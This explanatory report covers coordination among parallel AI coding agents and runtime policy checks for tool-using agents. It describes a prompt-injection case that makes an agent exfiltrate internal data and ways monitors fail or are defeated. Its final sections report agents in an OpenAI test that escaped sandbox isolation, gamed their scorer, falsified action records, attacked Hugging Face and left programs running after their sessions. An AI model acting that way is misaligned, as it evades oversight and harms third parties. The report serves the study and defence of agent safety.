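Coding agents are AI programs that write and test software, and companies often run several on the same project. The agents usually work on separate copies of the code, so two of them can edit the same line at the same time. The conflict appears only when somebody combines the copies.

### Branches, merges and two kinds of collision

Developers keep a project's code in a folder called a repository, and a program such as Git records the folder's history. An agent creates a branch, its own line of changes starting from an existing version of the code. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, a request to merge those changes into the main version.

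To merge two branches, Git finds the last version they have in common and compares each branch with it. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps the change. If both changed it in different ways, Git reports a textual conflict for a person or agent to resolve. It also reports a conflict if one branch edited a file that the other deleted, or if both added different files under the same name.

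In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that 79 per cent were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. They then tried merging one overlapping pair from each of several hundred repositories. Conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different products. The gap was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when they compared pairs within the same repositories.

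Git only compares text, so edits can merge cleanly and still not work together. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) gives an example with invoices. One agent replaces the field "amount", in dollars, with "amountCents", a whole number of cents. Another agent, working from the old code, writes a function in a different file that adds up the "amount" fields. After the merge, an invoice for $12.50 has an "amountCents" of 1250 and no "amount", so the total is wrong or the program crashes. If the first agent had changed the unit but kept the old name, the total would have been a hundred times too high.

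Agents' changes can clash even when each agent's tests pass, because each agent runs its tests on its own branch. Some of these clashes stop the combined program from compiling, which makes them easy to find, but others appear only when somebody runs it. Xu and colleagues counted only textual conflicts, so their figures understate how often agents' changes clash.

### Locks and optimistic concurrency control

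Database engineers have two standard solutions to a similar problem. A lock lets only one agent change a shared resource at a time, and the others wait until that agent releases it. Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting, but rejects an agent's edit if the shared data has changed since the agent read it.

Suppose two agents each want to add an entry to version 7 of a list. With a lock, the second agent can't start until the first has saved version 8. With optimistic concurrency control, both start from version 7. After the first agent saves version 8, the second agent's save fails, so the second agent has to start again from version 8.

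Both methods suit database operations that take milliseconds. A coding agent may work for minutes or hours, so other agents wait much longer for its locks, and a rejected change wastes much more work. Agents also tend to read large parts of a repository before changing anything, which gives them more to lock or check.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locks and optimistic concurrency control on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources. With locks, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run and finished only 4 per cent faster than working one at a time. With optimistic concurrency control, they had to discard their work and start again about once per run. That made them slower than working one at a time, and they used 83 per cent more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. With no coordination, they were fast,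 but only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly.

Locks may still be the better choice when an agent can skip a task that another has reserved. In a pilot described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), the software dropped any operation that couldn't get its lock. This eliminated the error under test and saved most of the computing that the dropped operation would have used, but the skipped work stayed undone.

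### Cursor's experiments

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first used locks to coordinate its agents. The agents had equal status and shared a file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock so that no two could claim the same task. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some failed to release the lock or stopped working while holding it, and some changed the file without taking the lock.

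Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, which was simpler and more robust. But the agents started avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes, so the project went long periods without progress. Lin blamed the lack of hierarchy. Both methods controlled who could write to the file, but neither made any agent responsible for the hard parts of the project.

The next step was to separate planners from workers. At first, a planner set out all the work in advance, but Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, found this too rigid. The system had to wait for its slowest worker, and agents that went in the wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next round. In the final design, planners keep exploring the code and creating tasks as the project develops, and they can hand whole areas to sub-planners. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the repository.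 It doesn't communicate with other workers, and it reports to its planner when it finishes.

This let hundreds of agents work at once. Over about a week, they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser, saving up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" agent that checked all the work before merging it, but removed the agent because hundreds of workers had to queue for it, as Waymo's cars queued for remote staff during the blackout.

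Cursor also tolerated some collisions. When it required every change to be completely correct, one small mistake could halt the system, as many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. When it allowed some errors, the error rate stayed low and steady. The browser was still buggy and incomplete (Fortune, 2026), so the experiment is better evidence that hundreds of agents can keep working together than that they can deliver finished software. Running so many agents for days is also expensive.

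*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares the browser system with a redesigned one. Both had to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. When both used Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and Cursor stopped it. A single file that 1,173 agents had worked on had 7,771 of those conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, by which time it passed 80 per cent of a test suite that the agents didn't know about.

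The old system's planners had also duplicated each other's work, producing three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. In the new system, a planner must make sure that no two areas it assigns involve the same design decision. Planners record their decisions in shared documents so that others can find them. If a file gets too large, the system in effect locks it, blocking new changes while an agent splits it up.

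Cursor also changed how it handles merge conflicts. In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July, Cursor had found that workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts for them. Cursor made all these improvements together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

### Dividing the work in advance

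Muku's NP-Bench, published in October 2026, tests planning against monitoring more directly. It compares agents working without coordination, agents warned by monitoring software when someone else changes a file that matters to them, and agents whose work a planner divides before they start.

The planner needs to know which files each task will change and which interfaces it relies on. An interface is the agreed form in which one part of a program uses another, such as the name and unit of the invoice field. The planner then applies three rules:

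1. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, the task that changes it merges first.
2. If two tasks would change the same file, the first on the list owns it, and the other agent has to put its new code elsewhere.
3. Tasks with no files in common can run at the same time, and the others go into separate batches.

Muku first tried the three arrangements on nine scripted scenarios, in which simulated agents made prepared edits and real Git software merged them.

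| | No coordination | Warnings | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that integrated cleanly | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines of code to rework | 54 | 49 | 0 |

Without coordination, agents succeeded only in the control scenario, where their tasks were unrelated. When one task followed another, warnings worked as well as planning because the second agent learned of the change before writing anything. When agents worked at the same time, warnings were no better than no coordination. They arrived after the conflicting edits, since an agent could write conflicting code before the software detected the first edit. When 32 agents rewrote one file at once, there were 31 conflicts with warnings and none with planning.

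Tasks that share no files are bound to merge cleanly, as Muku acknowledges, so the scripted result mostly confirms that the planner does what it should. To test whether real agents stick to the plan, Muku gave live agents the change from dollars to cents. With the plan, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 15 runs out of 15, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex in five out of five, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three out of five. Without the plan, no model succeeded in any run, with or without warnings. Agents warned that something might change still used the old field.

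A better model can't make up for this, because the new field's name isn't anywhere in the second agent's copy of the code. In further tests with up to eight agents relying on the changed field, all of them adapted when they had the plan and none did without it. Muku also tested whether agents would stay out of a file the plan had assigned to another agent, and they did in all five runs.

A similar experiment gave some agents a record of past decisions. The repository contained two login modules that looked equally suitable, but the team had approved only one. Agents that could see the record chose the approved module in every run, while those that couldn't always chose the other. Like the plan, the record gave agents a fact that they couldn't have worked out from the code.

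The live tests don't show whether the warnings failed because they were late or because they were vague. The warnings named only a file that a teammate might be editing, whereas the plan specified the new field's exact form and the merge order. Muku argues that real warnings are usually this vague, but hasn't yet tested a late but detailed warning.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, suggests that such a warning could work. It lets agents work without locks and notifies an agent when another changes something it has read. The agent judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. The system can also undo changes that happened in the wrong order. On the same ten sets of tasks, agents finished 1.4 times as fast as when working one at a time, and their results were nearly as reliable. Late monitoring is much more useful for software agents than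 for aircraft, because software agents can often undo the effects of a conflict.

A more serious limit of NP-Bench is that Muku listed the files for each task by hand. A real planner would have to predict them from a description of the task. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, used the histories of 97 repositories to estimate the effect of having to predict. Handling pull requests one at a time would have prevented all overlaps, but the work would typically have taken 167 per cent longer. A scheduler that knew exactly which files each request would change could have prevented all overlaps with a delay of 33 per cent. A program that had to predict the overlaps prevented about 92 per cent of them, with a delay of 65 per cent.

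Even a correct list of the files each agent will edit doesn't always prevent conflicts. In the same study, 79 of 167 textual conflicts were between pull requests that hadn't changed any of the same files. This can happen when two branches start from different versions of the code. Git compares both with their last common version, so it also counts changes that one branch inherited and the other didn't. The researchers could rebuild 48 of these pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. A planner should therefore control which version agents start from, as well as which files they edit.

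Most of Muku's live results come from only three to five runs. Three successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate from 23 to 88 per cent. Muku also built the planner and the benchmark, and chose the scenarios. The result of 15 successes against none is very unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single invented task.

### When nobody sees all the requests

A planner can divide the work only if it knows about all of it. In a large company, developers may each give their own agent a request without knowing what the others have asked for. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation. It has 155 pairs of requests based on real open-source projects. In 85 "contradictory" pairs, the two requests call for incompatible edits to the same code, although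 a single solution could satisfy both. In the other 70 pairs, called "complementary", the agents write separate pieces of code that have to work together.

One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first request was to make the function reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True" in every version of Python, and the second was to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar". One agent rewrote the body of the function, and the other added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict, and no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. A function that splits the name at the dots and applies the new rules to each part would have met both requests, and a single agent given both wrote one that passed.

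The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. A pair counts as a success only if the combined code satisfies both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Token cost on contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
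| Two in parallel, each aware of the other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two in parallel, exchanging messages | 20–32% | 63–77% | 1.42–2.23 |
| The same, each also seeing the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

In 58 per cent of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but the two solutions couldn't be combined, nearly always because of a textual conflict. In the most common failure on complementary pairs, as with the invoice field, the code merged cleanly but the two halves used different names or forms for the same data.

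When a lead agent saw both requests and delegated each to a separate agent, 58 per cent of the contradictory pairs succeeded, so using two agents does not by itself explain the problem. Success also fell in six other combinations of models and coding tools, from an average of 60 per cent on contradictory pairs with one agent to 19 per cent with two in parallel.

### Why messages helped so little

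The agents used the message channel and mostly discussed the right things, but they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients had read only 21 to 23 per cent of all messages before making their first edit. Agents instructed to treat messages as checkpoints and to read them before settling any interface did only slightly better on contradictory pairs than agents that could choose when to send and read messages.

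Agreement often didn't prevent conflicts either. On contradictory pairs, 59 per cent of conversations ended in a concrete agreement, for example on names or on who would edit what. The code still conflicted in 61 per cent of those cases. Two agents that had agreed on a design might both edit the same function, and a difference in quotation marks or variable names was enough for Git to report a conflict. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other.

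Success seems to depend on agreeing on a single owner for the contested code. When the agents could see each other's requests, they chose an owner in 85 per cent of conversations about contradictory pairs. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those without one, though part of that difference may be because easier tasks are also easier to divide. In 15 per cent of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which works for two agents but wouldn't work for a whole company.

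Better merging might help more than ParallACT suggests. Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining each pair of solutions and counted a success if any of them worked. Only one of the three used AI, and its model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A capable agent that could read both requests, more like the neutral agent in Cursor's new system, might successfully merge many of the pairs that failed.

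### Taking turns

Letting one agent finish before the other starts raised success on contradictory pairs from 16 to 54 per cent, with almost the same token use. The second agent can see the first one's finished code and build on it. In effect, the first agent holds a lock on the whole repository, so the second has to wait. If a hundred agents took turns and each needed ten minutes, the last would start after 16 and a half hours.

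Giving both agents a second turn used far more tokens and didn't improve the results. Showing them the history of each other's edits made them overwrite each other's work more often, in 30 per cent of handovers instead of 15. An agent that could see who had written a piece of code often took it for a failed attempt at its own task and replaced it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and extended it.

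Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that can't succeed without coordination, so their figures don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time. The results would probably be worse with more agents, because each would have more messages to read and more people's requests to accommodate.

### A shared record of finished work

Agents can also waste effort without causing any conflict in the code, by repeating a task someone else has already done. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested grite, a system that keeps a shared log of the tasks agents have claimed and completed. With 32 simulated agents and no coordination, 78 per cent of completed work repeated a task another agent had finished.

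Locks alone reduced duplicate work only to 64 per cent. They stopped two agents from doing the same task at once, but after one agent finished and released its lock, another could claim the task and repeat it. When agents also checked the log and skipped finished tasks, duplicate work fell to zero. The number of different tasks completed per round rose to 8, from 2.3 with no coordination. The locks also expire after a set time, so an agent that crashes can't block a task forever.

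Sarkar built the system being tested, and the agents were simple programs working on abstract tasks. They always checked the log when the rules told them to, but language models may not. Cursor found this problem with its shared file, and Mediratta and colleagues found it with messages. The study is good evidence that agents need a record of finished work as well as locks, but real agents are unlikely to eliminate duplicate work.

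### When to plan and when to adapt

Planning ahead is possible when one person or program sees all the requests and can tell which files and interfaces they will affect. For example, a team can plan ahead when changing an invoice field throughout its own software. If the details emerge only during the work, planners can keep revising the division of tasks, as Cursor's planners do.

Dividing coding work among agents may not be worth it. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and let some of them delegate parts to other agents. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on some hard tasks, but part of it came from extra checking, which a single agent could also do if told to.

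When requests come from people who don't know about each other, agents have to find out what the other agents are doing and adapt. ParallACT suggests that giving them a message channel and asking them to use it isn't enough. A more promising approach would be to have the repository's software show an agent any new messages before accepting its edit, and name one owner for each contested function. Whoever merges the work should then run both agents' tests on the combined code, with at least one test that uses the two changes together. In the invoice example, that test would have to create an invoice in cents and check the total.

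## Written policies and runtime checks for AI agents that use tools

Many AI agents take actions that nobody can reverse. A language model with access to tools (programs it can call) may send emails, pay bills or delete records. It often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so there may be no complete plan to check beforehand.

A company that doesn't want its agents to send customer data to outsiders can forbid this in the agents' instructions and rely on the models to comply. It can also make the action impossible, for example by giving the agents an email tool that accepts only company addresses. Researchers call this regimentation. Or it can leave the action possible, watch for violations and penalise them, which *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) calls enforcement.

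Making an action impossible is the strongest protection, but it also rules out harmless uses. For example, an agent that can email only colleagues can't answer a customer. Runtime enforcement is a compromise. Software outside the agent checks each action as the agent attempts it and blocks only those that break a rule.

### Punishing rule-breakers

An agent that knows a social law can exploit the agents that obey it. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) gives the example of a warehouse where every robot must return the tools it uses. A new designer, under pressure to improve performance, programs a robot to skip this step. That robot saves time, but the others fail at their tasks because the tools are missing. The warehouse's designer can't reprogram that robot but controls many of the others and can build some of them to punish any robot that breaks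 the law.

Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate how many punishers this takes in a game where agents meet in random pairs. If both obey the law, each gets 2 points. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 10 and the other loses 10. If both break it, each loses 5. Cheating an obedient agent therefore earns 8 points more than obeying would. A punisher answers an offender by breaking the law too, which leaves the offender with −5 instead of 2, a loss of 7. A lone offender does worse than an obedient agent if

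7 × number of punishers > 8 × number of obedient agents.

If the designer controls 100 agents, at least 54 must be punishers. Harsher punishment reduces that number. If an offender lost 80 points instead of 7 for meeting a punisher, ten punishers would be enough.

The threat of punishment works only if the punishers can detect violations and potential offenders weigh up the consequences. In theory, the punishers then never have to act, because everybody knows about them and breaking the law is no longer worthwhile. But an agent that breaks a rule by mistake, or because somebody has tricked it, isn't weighing up the consequences. Punishment also comes too late to prevent the first offence, which may be acceptable for a missing tool but not for a deleted customer database.

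### A written ban against monitored penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written rule with monitored penalties in a simulated market. Two language-model agents each ran a firm and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it, so the agents could earn more at their customers' expense by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on different products.

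In one arrangement, nothing prohibited collusion. In another, the agents' instructions included a written ban on it. In the last, software checked the public market results for signs of collusion, applied penalties from a published list and recorded its actions in a log that nobody could edit. Each arrangement had 90 runs across six pairings of models.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no ban and in 5.6 per cent of runs with monitoring and penalties. A written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. This fits Brafman and Tennenholtz's argument, since profit-seeking agents had a reason to avoid penalties but lost nothing by ignoring the ban.

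The monitored agents could also see the published rules and penalties, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being penalised from the effect of knowing more about the rules. The software's task was easy too, because all the evidence it needed was in the public results. Agents that coordinated through hidden messages would be harder to catch.

### Checking an action before it happens

A penalty can't undo an irreversible action, so developers also use checks that act first. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a system that intercepts an agent's actions and compares them with rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for an agent that tidies up a computer might be:

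- **Trigger:** the agent is about to delete a file.
- **Condition:** the file is outside the temporary folder.
- **Response:** hold the deletion and ask the user.

If the agent tries to delete a leftover file in the temporary folder, the trigger applies but the condition doesn't, so the deletion goes ahead. If it tries to delete the customer database, both apply, and the software waits for the user's answer. The rule works even if the model has misunderstood or ignored its instructions.

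Software can easily tell which folder a file is in. Other conditions are much harder to test, such as the one in AgentSpec's example for household robots, "do not throw valuable things into garbage can". A user can write the test for what counts as valuable or have a language model write it, which is quicker but riskier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

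Even a correct rule prevents harm only under certain conditions, which Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out:

- Every action that could do harm passes through the check. An agent that can also delete files through some other program can get around it.
- The system handles actions one at a time. Otherwise two agents might each confirm that a budget has $100 left, and each spend $80.
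- The check rejects every action that would break the rule, and does so before the action takes effect.
- If the check rejects an action or breaks down, the action doesn't go ahead.

The check also needs evidence from outside the model, because an agent can write that the user approved a deletion when the user did not.

Ferrando points out that if a monitor treats a blocked deletion as a lasting violation, it may refuse everything the agent tries afterwards, including deletions the user has approved. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal would be no better, because that would also erase the record of earlier approvals. The monitor should keep the blocked attempt on record but judge the next request by what has actually happened.

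### Violations spread over several steps or agents

Whether an email is safe to send can depend on what led up to it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarize a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent may follow that instruction. It is allowed to read the document, read internal files and send email, so checking each action separately reveals nothing wrong.

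The program FORGE records each event and links it to whatever may have influenced it, including the agent's own earlier steps, the messages it received and the results of its tools. FORGE labels the supplier's document as untrusted and the internal file as confidential, and passes these labels along the links. A rule then blocks any message with both labels from being sent to an outsider.

The links also run between agents. Suppose agent A reads the supplier's document and agent B handles the email:

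| Event | Untrusted influence | Confidential influence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the supplier's document | Yes | No | Allow |
| A passes the hidden instruction to B | Yes | No | Allow |
| B reads an internal file | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| B tries to email an outside address | Yes | Yes | Block |

Without the link from A to B, B's email would have only the confidential label, and the rule would let it through.

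FORGE can be too cautious. It treats an earlier event that may have influenced an email as if it did, so it could block a message that contains nothing confidential. Even so, in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions, it was as secure as an established information-tracking method and let agents complete substantially more of their work. Its guarantee depends on a correct policy and an accurate record of the links between events.

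Some violations also require a monitor to combine different kinds of evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and changes the cargo list so that only a free-text note mentions ammunition. Then it sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible alone, but an aircraft with that marking may not carry ammunition. To stop the last step, a monitor has to track the marking and the aircraft's position and interpret the note. In simulations, three specialised monitors together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them missed a substantial share.

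### How well runtime checks work

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. It suits agents that plan as they go, because it can check each action when the agent proposes it. But the guarantees they found cover only single steps or short sequences.

Blocking single actions can also achieve little. In a study of agents that handled customer transactions, the checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When a check blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. Researchers call this the verifier tax. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the survey's nine main findings. Each of the seven rests on only one or two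 studies in narrow settings, so other kinds of agent may do much better or worse.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded agent runs. The rules, which required prior approval for deleting things, turning off protections, making payments, sending information out and changing device settings, flagged 71.8 per cent of attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from chains of ordinary-looking steps. They also flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks in AgentDojo, but 29.3 per cent of its harmless runs as well.

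The AgentDojo recordings don't include approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action whether or not a user had approved it. In the banking tasks, where both attackers and honest users move money, the rules flagged 97 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent of harmless runs. They would probably raise fewer false alarms in a system that recorded approvals, but the study can't show how many fewer.

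A warning is also much less useful if it comes late. In AgentDojo, the rules flagged 52 per cent of successful attacks before the final harmful action, usually by only one step, and another 18 per cent at that action. In STAC, they flagged 12 per cent beforehand and 61 per cent at the final step. Attacks first flagged at the final step could still be stopped if each action were held until it had been checked, but not if the monitor reported afterwards.

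Attackers can also tamper with the history that a monitor relies on. A simple payment check might accept any account number that already appears in the agent's records, so an attacker only has to plant the number in a document. In the study, one planted line defeated this kind of check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting information only from the lookup that was supposed to produce it prevented this without causing more false alarms.

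The evidence against runtime checks comes mainly from one study. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested three safeguards, or gates, using 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. One gate checked the evidence before the agent changed a record, another asked the agent to correct a change that had failed the check, and the last handed the conversation to a person. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of conversations, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The gates did not reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount.

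The gates probably rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. This doesn't explain the forbidden changes they let through as well, so a fuller summary might not solve the whole problem.

Having another language model review the conversations wasn't reliable either. Human reviewers confirmed forbidden changes in 11 conversations, but the model judge approved at least ten of them, and a stronger judge approved six. When Im gave the stronger judge the company's policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did, but it used the benchmark's answer key, which a company dealing with real customers doesn't have.

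The replay study and Im's experiment both illustrate a limit that Ferrando proves mathematically. If two situations look identical to a monitor but call for different decisions, the monitor can't get both right. For example, a payment the user approved and one the user didn't approve look the same in a record that omits approvals, so better rules won't help until approvals are recorded.

### People as approvers

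Developers often require a person to approve doubtful actions before the agent carries them out. The replay study's figures show how hard this review can be. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, ten of which contain an attack that would succeed. At the rates in AgentDojo, the five rules would flag seven of the attacks and about 2,900 harmless runs. About one in 420 flagged runs would be an attack, and if each run took 30 seconds to judge, the reviews would take more than 24 hours of staff time a day.

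An approver who says yes every time would be right in more than 99 per cent of these cases but would let through every attack. Few people would stay careful for long when there is rarely anything to find. The best remedy is to let software settle the clear cases and ask people to approve only actions that are both serious and irreversible.

Approvers also need the right information. If they see only an email's recipient and subject, they are no better off than Im's gates. Showing where the agent got the address and which files it had read would help, and a program like FORGE already records both. Each approval should also cover one specific action. If the system stores only that the user said yes, permission to delete one file can be used to delete another.

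### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its team spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

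Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They started looking for ways to fool the software that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent took part.

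The agents also organised themselves, somewhat like Cursor's planners and workers. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. They used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work on shared systems, but conflicts still occurred. In effect, they had made their own social law for a purpose that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

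OpenAI had relied on a rule of isolation to prevent the agents from contacting each other. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that wasn't designed to keep its users apart. The agents could make contact using only the permissions they already had for ordinary work, so a check on one agent at a time could have missed it.

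METR didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so its investigation doesn't establish what staff or software were watching at the time. But the first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack began on 11 July. A monitor would only have needed to detect that supposedly isolated agents were answering each other, not recognise an attack.

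Monitoring would also have needed trustworthy records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their actions. These cases were small tests, and the agents falsified records to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A monitor reading those transcripts would still have been misled, so it should use records made by software the agents can't access.

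### Stopping a job from outside

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI later said the incident had shown that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. On 20 September, another research model got past the network barriers and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a layered approach, with containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

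One part of this is a central way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works as follows, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026):

1. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, which checks whether the job still has permission.
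3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated.
4. The software that runs the model then refuses the job's requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the huge number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. It put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is spread across many projects and changes often, so a safeguard there would be easy to lose. The check can stop agents without their cooperation.

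If Control Room breaks down, the models refuse all research requests. This default is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money, but it would be a poor choice for a robotaxi on a freeway.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to stop the job, and that decision may take much longer. Under rules introduced in August, OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The agent can apparently keep working while people investigate, whereas a permission prompt holds the action until a person answers. At their average rate in July, the agents on the message board would have sent about 280 messages and files in half an hour, compared with five or six in 35 seconds.

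Halting a model's output also doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started. In July, some agents set up programs to send information back to the others after their runs had ended. To stop these programs, OpenAI would also have to shut down the machines running them or cut their network access.
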